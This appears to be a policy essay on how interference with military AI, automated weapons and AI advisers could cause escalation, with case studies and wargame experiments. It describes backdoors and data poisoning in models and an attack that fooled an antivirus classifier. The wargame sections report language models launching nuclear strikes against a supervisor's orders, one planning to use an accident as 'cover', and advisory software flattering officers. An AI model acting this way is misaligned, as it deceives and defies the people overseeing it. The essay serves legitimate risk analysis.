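Accidental escalation can begin when interference causes a failure that nobody foresaw. Suppose country A jams the identification signals that country B's air-defence battery uses, so that a small surveillance drone can slip past. A's engineers expect the battery to hold fire, but its designers anticipated jamming and programmed it to treat any unidentified aircraft as hostile once jamming begins. The battery shoots down the crewed patrol aircraft that A flies along the border every morning. A's leaders assume that B's government ordered the shot, and they retaliate. B's government would like to deny ordering it, but its officers don't yet know why the battery fired. By explaining the failure honestly, B would also show A how to cause it again.

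In inadvertent escalation, leaders act deliberately but on false information, because their AI is insecure, badly trained or unsuited to the question. Suppose state A hides a small raid by feeding false reports of supply convoys into state B's decision-support system. The software combines them with genuine radio traffic and estimates an 80% chance of a general offensive. B's leaders move reserves to the border as a precaution. A's leaders have no offensive planned, so the only reason they can see for the move is that B is about to attack.

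Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a compromised decision-support system could also underestimate the harm a strike would do to civilians. Researchers have seen the underlying faults in experiments with leading AI models, but experiments are weaker evidence than a failure in a real headquarters. If a system has misled B's leaders once, they might dismiss its next warning even if it is true. *AI and International Security* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists relying too little on AI, as well as relying on it too much, as a possible cause of escalation.

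Leaders may deliberately escalate a conflict when they discover that somebody has compromised a system they depend on. Suppose a state's technicians find unfamiliar code on the computers that guide its missiles. The missiles still pass their tests, but the tests could miss code that activates only under certain conditions, and the technicians don't know what the intruder changed. The state's leaders may be tempted to fire the missiles while they still work.

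Whether B's leaders give in to the pressure to strike first depends heavily on how likely they think war is. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a later war would do B 60 points of harm if its missiles work and 100 if they fail, while starting the war today would do 70. Before the discovery, B's leaders put the chance of failure at 10%, so a later war would do 64 points of harm on average. Afterwards they put it at 50%, and the average rises to 80. If they think war is 90% likely, the expected harm from waiting rises from about 58 to 72, and striking first now looks slightly better. If they think war is only 30% likely, the expected harm from waiting is just 24, and they would do better to take the missiles out of service and rebuild the software. Hoffman and Kim similarly expect the pressure towards deliberate escalation when conflict appears imminent.

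CNAS (2026) expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI, partly because opponents can compromise the systems. If so, discovering an intruder could do more damage than anything the intruder changed. Hoffman and Kim see a broader dilemma in which leaders want AI because it reduces their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy, but relying on it makes them uncertain about the AI.

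### Cut links, false data and hidden access

Jamming a link cuts off information, and the system then does whatever its engineers programmed it to do in response. A jammed drone may circle, go home, land or continue its attack. Engineers can change the setting before every mission, so the side doing the jamming may know only what the last drone did. Jamming also stops the opponent's operators from calling off a mistaken attack.

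False data can send a working weapon off target. If an army protects its headquarters by shifting an incoming missile's apparent position by 2 km, the missile may land 2 km away in an empty field, a village or, near a border, another country. The people who sent the false signal may not have checked what lay in the new path, especially if they had only seconds to act.

Hidden access to a network may have no visible effect until somebody uses it or finds it. Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, argues that machine learning gives states more reason to seek such access early. White-box attacks, which are designed using the target model's parameters, are more reliable than attacks designed on a substitute model.

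Hoffman describes how researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber fooled a machine-learning antivirus product without breaking into the systems of its maker, Cylance. Using public information, they found strings of characters that the model strongly associated with harmless files. When they added these strings to 384 malicious files, the product classified 84% of them as harmless. Cylance disputed that the trick was universal and said it had soon fixed the flaw. The model inside an air-defence battery is much harder for outsiders to obtain than that antivirus product. To learn as much about it, an attacker would probably have to enter the network where engineers develop it, perhaps years before a war.

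Defenders also have a reason to break into an opponent's network. Retraining a model to resist one deception can leave it open to another, so they want to know which deceptions the opponent has prepared, and the most direct way to find out is to look inside that network. An intruder who only wants to protect his own side may leave the same traces as one who is preparing an attack, and the people who find those traces will probably assume he is preparing an attack. Hoffman calls his forecast speculative, and it concerns AI that defends computer networks. AI in weapons may differ because its models are often harder to reach and the opponent has fewer chances to probe them.

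Intruders can also affect systems they did not mean to target. Engineers often build new models by adapting an existing one, and a backdoor in the original can survive the adaptation. Intruders who corrupt a supplier's general image model to weaken B's battery might also weaken civilian products built on it, or a system that their own allies bought from the same supplier.

Interference also makes ordinary faults more dangerous. Complex military AI will have accidents of its own, and people may struggle to tell them from foreign interference, as Kunertova (2026) notes in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. If B knows that A has been hacking its systems, B's officers will suspect A whenever a battery malfunctions, even if the cause is a coding error. They will have little reason to believe A's denial,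 because A would also deny it if it were guilty.

### Systems that also serve nuclear forces

Some satellites, radars and communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, analysed the danger this creates. US early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles but can also help to defend against conventional ones. An opponent who is losing aircraft and ships in a conventional war has a military reason to disable the satellites. Officials in Washington could interpret the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.

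Acton's argument doesn't depend on AI, but AI could make the shared use harder for an attacker to see. An attacker can observe a satellite's orbit from outside, but not which headquarters use a model's output. Suppose B uses one image model to find all of A's missile launchers, some of which carry nuclear warheads. A's engineers poison the model's data to hide the conventional launchers from air strikes. During a crisis, B discovers that it may have lost track of the nuclear launchers too, and its leaders wonder whether A is hiding its nuclear forces before using them.

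Kunertova reports a workshop of policy experts and scholars who concluded that using AI in an attack does not in itself lower the threshold for nuclear war, and that the target, the physical damage and the casualties matter more. This is compatible with Acton's concern, which is entirely about the choice of target. Kunertova also points out that Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in 2024 to put more emphasis on attacks from the air, explicitly including drones, as a condition for nuclear use. Governments may set conditions for nuclear use that their opponents do not expect.

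### What three safe trials are worth

A careful attacker would test an operation first. Suppose A captures one of B's anti-drone guns and jams its identification receiver three times on a test range. Each time, the gun locks itself and alerts the crew. A's commanders want to know how likely the gun is to do something unsafe the fourth time, such as firing at an airliner.

By the zero-failure rule, three clean trials exclude only unsafe rates above 63% at the usual 95% confidence. To get a single estimate, the engineers need an assumption about what was likely before the trials. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every unsafe rate p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. A gun with unsafe rate p would pass all three trials with probability (1 − p)³, so the engineers weight each value of p by that amount and take the average:

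∫ p(1 − p)³ dp / ∫ (1 − p)³ dp = (1/20) / (1/4) = 1/5

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. In general, after s unsafe outcomes in n trials, the estimated chance that the next outcome is unsafe is (s + 1) / (n + 2). This is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the 18th century. With no unsafe outcomes in three trials, it gives (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 1 in 5.

An army would rarely jam just one gun. If ten guns share the same software, and so the same unknown p, the chance that at least one of them does something unsafe is 10 / (n + 11):

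| Safe trials | Chance that the next outcome is unsafe | Chance of at least one unsafe outcome in the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 71% |
| 10 | 8% | 48% |
| 30 | 3% | 24% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% |

These figures depend on the prior. Under a uniform prior, the chance of an unsafe outcome before any trials is one half, which is too pessimistic if A's engineers know similar guns well. If they instead start from an estimate of 1 in 20, weighted as 20 earlier trials, three safe trials lower it to 1 in 23. That is much more reassuring than the 1 in 5 from the uniform prior, but nearly all of the reassurance comes from what the engineers already believed about other guns.

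The gun in the field may also differ from the captured one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that B has changed the software since the capture, and A's engineers can only guess that the new version has a 50% chance of an unsafe outcome. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 29%. Running 300 safe trials instead of three would cut this only to about 15%, because tests of the old version give no information about the new one. A would gain more from finding out which version B is using. A could also jam the fielded guns in short bursts when no other aircraft are near, although B might notice and change the software again.

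Kunertova recommends that NATO keep the internal design of its sensitive AI systems hidden, so that adversaries can't judge the real consequences of an attack. This should discourage cautious attackers, for the reasons the calculation shows. But an attacker who goes ahead anyway will know less about what the system will do, and the people near it bear some of that risk. NATO could keep the design secret but still disclose that its weapons hold fire when they lose their identification signals, though an enemy could then use jamming to stop them from firing.

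### Russian drones over Poland

Recent jamming near NATO's borders is a partial check on these scenarios. On 10 September 2025, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, drones crossed into Poland for several hours. Polish authorities counted 19 airspace violations, and NATO forces shot down up to four drones, according to an AP story in Newsday (2025). Photographs of the debris showed that the drones were Russian, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. They were probably Gerberas, cheap drones that can carry explosives or serve as decoys.

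Governments still dispute why the drones entered Poland. Russian officials denied targeting the country. The chief of Belarus's general staff said the drones had gone off course after being jammed, and that Belarus had warned Poland and Lithuania about approaching aircraft (Michigan Public, 2025). Several European leaders believed Russia had sent the drones deliberately, and a Council on Foreign Relations analysis called the incursion a likely deliberate provocation.

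The jamming explanation is technically possible. According to Meduza's *Poland’s unwanted visitors*, Gerbera drones probably rely on basic satellite-navigation antennas that are easy to jam or deceive, and they often veer far off course. Russia's more expensive Gerans have antennas designed to resist such interference. Gerberas had strayed into Belarus, Lithuania and Latvia before, but never in such numbers.

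Those numbers are the main reason to suspect intent. *Russia's drone incursions* (Buchanan Ponczek and Linnainmäki, 2025) contrasts the 19 drones with the one or two in earlier episodes. If each of 400 drones had an independent 1 in 200 chance of straying into Poland, about two would do so on an average night, and 19 would be practically impossible. But a single jammer can affect every drone within its range, so strays may arrive in groups. Nineteen is still far more than in any earlier episode, which makes intent plausible, but the count alone can't prove it.

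The incident led to a bigger military response than earlier crossings, which NATO countries had tolerated. It was the first time NATO was known to have fired shots in response to Russia's war in Ukraine. Poland closed four airports while the drones were overhead and called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty (Wikipedia, *2025 Russian drone incursion into Poland*). Two days later, NATO launched Operation Eastern Sentry. But a NATO source told Reuters that the alliance was not treating the incursion as an attack (Euromaidan Press, *NATO jets shoot down Russian drones in Poland*, 2025). The allies fired at the drones but not at the Russian forces that had launched them.

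### Ukrainian drones over Finland and the Baltic states

In 2026 Ukrainian drones began to stray into NATO countries during attacks on Russian oil ports. One crashed in Lithuania on 23 March, and others came down in Latvia and Estonia two days later. The one in Estonia hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), by the Polish research centre OSW, names Russian electronic warfare as the likely cause. On 29 March two drones came down in Finland. The Finnish authorities confirmed that they were Ukrainian, and Kyiv apologised and blamed Russian interference, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026).

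By December, Estonia had counted 39 entries into its airspace by Ukrainian drones, on 12 days, and six drones had fallen on its territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). The Estonian defence minister listed human or technical errors in setting the drones' routes among the possible causes. So jamming may not explain a drone's course, even when its origin is certain.

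Ukraine makes the stronger claim that Russia steers the drones into NATO countries on purpose. Its foreign minister said on 31 March that Ukraine had intelligence supporting this, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says* (2026). Lithuanian and Estonian ministers have said much the same. Russia accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover for its attacks.

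*Baltic drone incidents and Russian narratives*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, offers the simpler explanation that Russia relies heavily on jamming because it has too few conventional air defences for the number of drones it faces. Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO*, a Polish news report, cites a Finnish military estimate that Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones towards targets around the eastern Gulf of Finland in a single week in March. The handful of crashes in neighbouring countries that month would be well under 1% of that number. A small heading error can also take a drone across the border. A drone that is 5 degrees off its heading is almost 9 km off course after 100 km, and the Auvere plant is 2 km from the Russian border. Defensive jamming would produce a low share of strays like this, although that doesn't exclude deliberate steering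 in some cases.

Other countries bore some of the consequences, whatever Russia intended. In May a drone crashed near an oil storage site in the Latvian city of Rezekne. The incident split the governing coalition, and Prime Minister Evika Silina announced her resignation on 14 May, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). Five days later Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed, without evidence, that Ukrainian drone personnel were based in Latvia, and said that the locations of Latvian "decision-making centers" were well known.

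On the same day, a Romanian F-16 on NATO duty shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia, and Kyiv apologised again, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia is “directing” Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says* reports. In March, Finnish pilots had identified a drone but held fire because shooting it down might have caused damage on the ground, according to Gamereactor's *Finland reports territorial violation by drones*, which relays a Reuters report.

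Estonia advised Ukraine to choose other routes for its attacks, but on 11 November NATO scrambled jets after at least four more drones strayed into the Baltic states (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). No NATO country attacked Russia or Ukraine over the crossings.

None of this reporting attributes the crossings to AI, and a drone can follow satellite signals without it. The crossings are evidence that interference can send weapons into countries outside a war, but not that AI makes this more likely. AI might even make it less likely. Kunertova describes drones that find their position without satellite navigation, by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures. A Ukrainian drone with such a system might have reached the port despite the jamming. Russian engineers would then have a reason to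 try to fool the camera, and they have less experience of where a drone goes once its camera is fooled.

### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 was approaching Grozny in southern Russia while Ukrainian drones were attacking the region. The crew reported losing satellite navigation. After something damaged the aircraft, they flew it across the Caspian Sea, and it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. In a preliminary report in February 2025, Kazakh investigators described external damage and metal fragments in the airframe, but did not say which weapon had caused the damage.

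Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, said within days that fire from the ground had hit the airliner and that electronic warfare had made it uncontrollable. He thought Russia had not done it on purpose, but accused Russian officials of trying to hide the cause. President Vladimir Putin at first apologised only for the incident having happened in Russian airspace. In October 2025 he told Aliyev that two Russian missiles had exploded about 10 metres from the aircraft, and mentioned a Ukrainian drone in the area and technical faults in the air-defence system.

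Since Putin's admission, the role of the missiles is no longer seriously disputed, but the role of jamming is less clear. Jamming may have put the airliner off its expected course or disrupted the defenders' own equipment, but the public record establishes neither. Any jamming near Grozny probably came from Russian forces protecting themselves, not from Ukraine interfering with a Russian battery. The phrase "technical faults" is too vague to show what failed, and there is no public evidence that AI classified the airliner or launched the missiles.

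The case still resembles the accidental route, because air defences under drone attack fired at an aircraft that neither government wanted to hit. Azerbaijan publicly accused Russia and demanded compensation, and relations between the two deteriorated for months, but Azerbaijan did not use force. Its restraint is only modest evidence that states forgive such accidents, because Azerbaijan is much weaker than Russia and would have had little to gain from a fight.

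### The evidence for restraint

Hoffman notes that cyber operations, too, have rarely provoked forceful responses. Kunertova cites research by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider as evidence that cyberattacks can restrain escalation and even calm a crisis. She also cites war games by Erik Lin-Greenberg, which suggest that shooting down a large drone is less likely to lead to escalation than shooting down a crewed aircraft.

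An episode from 2019 fits both findings. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory air strike. US officials then told reporters that American forces had launched a cyberattack on Iranian computers that helped to control missiles. Iran did not respond with open military force. One episode can't show what would have happened if the air strike had gone ahead, but the cyberattack gave Trump a way to respond that was unlikely to kill anyone.

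Physical accidents have also ended without war. CNAS's *Time to Act* (2023) describes an Indian missile that landed in Pakistan in March 2022 and a missile that exploded in the Polish village of Przewodów later that year. Both raised fears of escalation, but neither led to a military response. In each case, leaders had time to find out what had happened before they had to decide how to respond.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this record. First, Hoffman cites the scholars Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, who argue that cyber competition has steadily intensified over three decades and may not stay contained. They accept that cyber operations can sometimes calm a dispute, but think that in a crisis such operations could speed up the path to war. Second, the record is selective, because most operations have been espionage and subversion, and states tend to choose operations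 that they expect the other side to tolerate. Quiet responses to stolen emails are therefore weak evidence of how a government would respond if its missile force were disabled on the eve of a war.

Kunertova argues that military AI has no vulnerabilities that are "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks, although the consequences can be greater when a force depends on AI to see and decide. Experts at her workshop discussed an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by a swarm of AI-enabled drones. They tended to choose diplomacy and electronic warfare first, then physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They evidently regarded jamming as one of a government's milder options.

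A workshop can't reproduce the pressure that leaders would feel in a real attack, and one imaginary scenario is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. The claim about vulnerabilities is mostly right for stolen passwords, altered files and decoys. It is less convincing for a backdoor in a model's weights, because engineers can't read weights like code. They may never learn what the attacker planned, and that lasting doubt drives the deliberate route.

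### When holding back costs more

Jamming an air-defence battery can stop it from firing without killing its crew, who can use it again when the jamming ends. Bombing the battery would probably kill them. An army that gives up interference may therefore use more explosives or lose more of its own people.

Commanders can roughly compare the two risks. Suppose that jamming a battery before a rescue flight would save ten lives on average, but an unsafe outcome would destroy an airliner with 150 people aboard. Jamming saves lives overall only if the chance of an unsafe outcome is below 10/150, or about 7%. Three trials on a captured battery can't show that the chance is that low, since the estimate was 20% even assuming the software had not changed. If all civilian traffic has left the area and an unsafe outcome would kill five people, jamming saves lives overall even if it always causes that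 outcome, so clearing the airspace can do more for safety than running another hundred trials.

This calculation leaves out the chance that an unsafe outcome widens the war. That chance matters less between countries already fighting at full strength than between countries in a tense peace. Giving up jamming would do little to make Russia and Ukraine safer from each other, and a country that faces thousands of drones in a month will not give it up. Such a country would do better to consider how to protect its neighbours, for example by warning them at once when drones go off course, as Belarus says it did in 2025.

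A state loses least by not interfering with an opponent's systems in peacetime and when those systems also serve nuclear forces. Hidden access to a warning system could be used in a future war, but the state that has it can't safely test what using it would do, and an opponent who discovered it during a crisis could be frightened into acting first. Giving up the access would still mean losing a possible way to learn that an opponent's threatened attack is a bluff.

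## How failures spread between automated forces and advisers

A weapon can fire at the wrong aircraft even if nobody has jammed or hacked it. If people on the other side choose the response, they may have time to find out what happened before responding, but an automated response can lead to a second mistaken shot before anyone on either side has heard about the first. Advisory software usually works more slowly, though one fault in it can mislead every headquarters that uses it.

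### The flash crash as a model for war

In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eckersley (2018) argues that the greatest risk of military AI comes from interactions among many complex systems, especially those of opposing countries. Each army can test its own system, but not how it interacts with the opponent's.

Suppose country A's border guns track any drone within 5 km and fire if the drone points a targeting radar at them. Country B's drones switch on their targeting radar whenever something tracks them. Both rules seem sensible, and neither side's trials would reveal a fault, but the first drone to come within 5 km starts a fight.

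Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, has called this kind of conflict a "flash war". The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by about 9% during the day, mostly within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. US regulators traced the crash to one company's large automated sell order, after which fast trading programs sold contracts back and forth. Prices could collapse this way without any program malfunctioning. Eckersley also blames a trader who placed orders by hand.

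The comparison fails in an important way, because the exchanges could pause trading and undo trades. Software at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. Afterwards the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Nobody has the power to pause two armies at once or undo a missile strike, though states could try to agree on a substitute for the pause. Eckersley similarly argues that people can usually recover from cascading failures in finance and communications but may not be able to in war.

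In other respects the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading programs all watch the same prices and respond in thousandths of a second, whereas weapons take time to find and reach a target, and their ammunition runs out. In peacetime, most of them are too far apart to hit each other. A flash war is most plausible where automated forces are already within range of each other, such as along a disputed border or between two fleets.

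### From a wrong shot to a wider war

Some invented numbers show how quickly rare errors add up. Suppose that A has 50 automated units, and each fires at a wrong target once in 100,000 hours on average. Over a 30-day crisis, or 720 hours, the chance of at least one false engagement is:

1 − e^(−50 × 720 / 100,000) = 1 − e^(−0.36) = 30%

If B has 50 similar units, the exponent doubles to −0.72 and the chance of at least one false engagement on either side rises to 51%. One error in 100,000 hours is already a demanding standard, because demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 hours without a false engagement, or 34 years of continuous testing with a single unit.

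The calculation assumes that units fail independently. If all 50 use the same model, and that model makes errors in snow, they may fail together. Suppose A's errors always come in groups of ten, with the same average number of errors. The chance of any error on A's side then falls from 30% to about 3.5%, but when errors do occur, B sees ten guns fire at once, which looks much more like an order than an accident.

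A false engagement is not yet escalation. Several other things have to happen first, and automation can remove some of the points at which people might stop them. These probabilities are also invented:

| What has to happen next | People control the response | Weapons return fire automatically |
|---|---|---|
| The shot hits something that matters to the other side | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Officers there take it for a deliberate attack | 1 in 4 | Not needed |
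| They hit back before learning otherwise | 1 in 2 | Certain |
| Leaders on the first side order a wider attack | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| All of these | 1 in 32 | 1 in 4 |
| Chance of escalation in 30 days, with 100 units | 2% | 16% |

The weapons make the same number of initial errors in both columns, but the risk is about seven times higher in the second because nobody asks whether the first shot was a mistake.

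Automatic fire can also provoke more automatic fire. Let R be the average number of further shots that each shot provokes. If R is below 1, the exchange dies out after an average of 1 / (1 − R) shots in total, which is two shots when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the exchange can keep growing until somebody stops it or the ammunition runs out.

The delay between shots then matters. If R is 1.2 and each response takes ten seconds, the guns can fire 12 rounds of responses in the two minutes officers need to stop them, and the last round averages about nine shots. If the guns had to wait a minute before returning fire, they could fire only two rounds. But a crew facing a real missile attack can't wait a minute, so this remedy suits border guns better than missile defences.

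### How bad advice spreads

A decision-support system cannot fire, so its errors have to pass through people. Rosen and Anderson-Samways divide its possible failures into technical and institutional ones. Some technical failures need an enemy, such as a backdoor that makes the software recommend allied forces as targets. Others can arise without one:

- The software learns to satisfy a flawed measure of success. If its developers reward it for confirmed targets, it may favour unimportant targets that are easy to confirm.
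- A goal that worked in training fails elsewhere. Software trained to give advice consistent with existing doctrine may do badly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics.
- It tells officers what they want to hear, for example by giving a low estimate of civilian casualties when a high one would complicate the mission.
- It recommends escalation because it looks for the best tactical result and gives too little weight to the political consequences.

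The institutional failures include automation bias and a tendency to check advice less carefully when it matches what officers already believe. Officers who rarely have to make their own assessments may also lose the skill. These problems can reinforce one another. If a commander expects an attack and the software's output supports that expectation, she will have even less reason to look for contrary evidence.

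Errors in software advice can also spread between two opponents, A and B. Suppose A's software wrongly raises its estimate of an attack, and A's officers move missiles out of their base as a precaution. B's satellites photograph the empty base, B's software raises its own estimate, and B puts its aircraft on alert. A's software then treats the alert as confirmation of its first warning. Each recommendation is reasonable given the data, but the data include the effects of the first mistake. People have hours to intervene, unlike in a flash war, but neither side can see that the warning began with an error.

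### Wargames with machines and models

In a 2020 RAND wargame about autonomous systems, human players used different levels of autonomy to signal their resolve, and the speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. The game showed that such escalation is possible but did not measure how often it would happen.

In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues let language models make the decisions for eight invented countries, with options that ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Stanford HAI's summary, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports that all five models tested showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones and that nuclear strikes were rare. It also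 describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and depend heavily on the scenario. Later summaries sometimes omit the words "can be". All of these 2024 models are now far out of date.

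In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

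At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level move, which could be only a threat, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 changed most between scenarios. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Its median peak action rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening all-out nuclear attack. If deadlines made no difference, a win-loss split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

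Payne acknowledges that the deadlines also came with different stories. Two of the four deadline scenarios described the model's country or government as facing destruction, and one included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". These stories can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also won all four of its games in the other two scenarios.

The scoring helps explain the lack of concessions. A side gained territory by choosing a more extreme action than its opponent, and won the game by gaining enough territory. A concession therefore moved a player towards defeat, while civilian deaths did not affect the score. A human who wanted only to win might have played much the same way.

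### Accidents inside the game

Payne's games also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the software would replace it with an action up to three steps higher. The software reported the accident only to the model whose action it had replaced. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games, which mainly reflects the rate Payne chose. At 10% per action, 19 nuclear-level actions would give an 86% chance of at least one accident.

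After an accident, the models could have explained it in a public statement, but some planned to exploit it instead. One wrote in its reasoning that the accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". An AI adviser that reasoned this way in a real crisis might discourage leaders from admitting a mistake, even though a quick admission could stop the other side from retaliating.

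All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one. Payne writes in his main text that GPT-5.2 chose lesser actions in the other two and accidents raised them to all-out war, but in some footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself. The main text's account fits the rules, since both lesser actions were within three steps of all-out war.

The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* uses the main account to parody the alarming headlines about the study. Its title is accurate about these games, but readers can learn almost nothing about the real risk of nuclear war from it or from the headlines.

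### The same question with different rules

Nobody seems to have repeated Payne's games exactly. In the nearest check, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied which real country the model was advising, shuffled the options and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

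In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, mostly threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, and was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

These rates are much lower than Payne's partly because they are per decision and his are per game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 30 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, 44% of games would include nuclear use. The scoring, the opponent's behaviour and the different models may explain the rest of the gap.

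Jensen and colleagues also found that models often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. A staff officer who got a cautious recommendation could have got a more aggressive one by asking again. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

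Touchent tested nine models in a one-decision game. The model advised an invented country that could destroy an opponent without risk of retaliation, and the instructions were to win. In one version the country was certain to win anyway, so the strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 12 of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese.

Telling the model which language to write its analysis in had an even larger effect. When Touchent told the same model to write all its analysis in English, the launch rate in the English version rose from 40% to 93%. The rate was 37% when he asked for the analysis in Japanese and left the rest of the prompt in English. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language and scenario.

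GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. In Touchent's game, where a strike carried no penalty and guaranteed victory, it launched almost every time. In Payne's games, it never chose all-out nuclear war, if the main text is right. In the multiple-choice test, no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9% of answers about escalation. The options and stakes differed too much for a direct comparison, but the results give no reason to think GPT-5.2 has a fixed level of aggression.

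### What a real staff could learn

The experiments show that a model's restraint in one test is weak evidence of restraint in another with different wording, deadlines or rules. They aren't a basis for estimating how likely a real headquarters would be to escalate. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. An officer in a real crisis would probably ask directly, and might also be using a version that the supplier had adapted for military work.

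A real staff also has people who can reject the advice. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of the three experiments from 2026 measured how a model's recommendation affects the people who receive it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on simulated nuclear crises when they warn about escalation, so their warning is plausible but untested for real staffs.

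An army could test this fairly cheaply by running the same exercise with 40 staff teams, giving half of them the software, and comparing how far each group escalates. It could also make some of the software's recommendations one step more aggressive and see how many officers follow them. The officers, procedures and software would be real, though the stakes would still be invented.

### Overtrust, undertrust and nuclear forces

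Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about whether AI makes nuclear war more likely, because states have barely begun to use modern AI in their nuclear forces. Instead, he offers a theory about how trust in a technology changes over time.

People at first trust a new technology too much. Disappointment and accidents then make them trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do. Horowitz illustrates too little trust with Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better designs were already mature.

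Officers who trust nuclear warning software too much may accept a false alarm, and those who trust it too little may ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz considers the period of overtrust the most dangerous and suggests that slightly too little trust could be a useful precaution.

His theory also depends on second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack and could be used to retaliate. A state confident in these forces can wait and check a warning, so it has less reason to accept unreliable AI to gain speed. Automation may be more tempting to a state that fears losing its weapons in the first hour, and Horowitz suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples.

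AI could weaken that confidence by helping an opponent track submarines and mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts this would make a first strike attractive. The attacker would have to find nearly all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and submarines are hard to follow because sensors work and communicate poorly underwater.

The experiments are most relevant to his assumption that people's trust in a system comes to match its performance as they gain experience with it. This is easier when performance is stable. A crew can learn that a radar misses one target in ten, but it is much harder to learn how far to trust a model whose launch rate rises from 40% to 93% when one instruction is added. Suppliers also replace their models every few months, so some of what officers learn about one version may not apply to the next.

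The results also complicate Horowitz's argument that armies test their systems carefully because they want them to work. An army could test an adviser thoroughly with one set of instructions and still be surprised by how it behaves when somebody changes them. Horowitz accepts that algorithms can fail outside the conditions they were built for, so the results don't refute him, but they make an army's desire for working systems less reassuring.

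None of the experiments tests his claim about second-strike forces, which concerns what governments choose to automate. The answers about North Korea are not evidence for it, because they show only what models recommend to a country with that name. Better evidence would come from comparing how much nuclear-armed states automate with how secure they believe their weapons are, but most of that information is secret.

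Even if Horowitz is right about nuclear forces, his argument gives less reason to expect that conventional forces will avoid a flash war. A country with well-hidden missile submarines has little reason to automate its nuclear warning system, but it may still automate the guns on its border, because a wrong shot there would not put its submarines at risk.

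## What rival states can agree to reduce the risk

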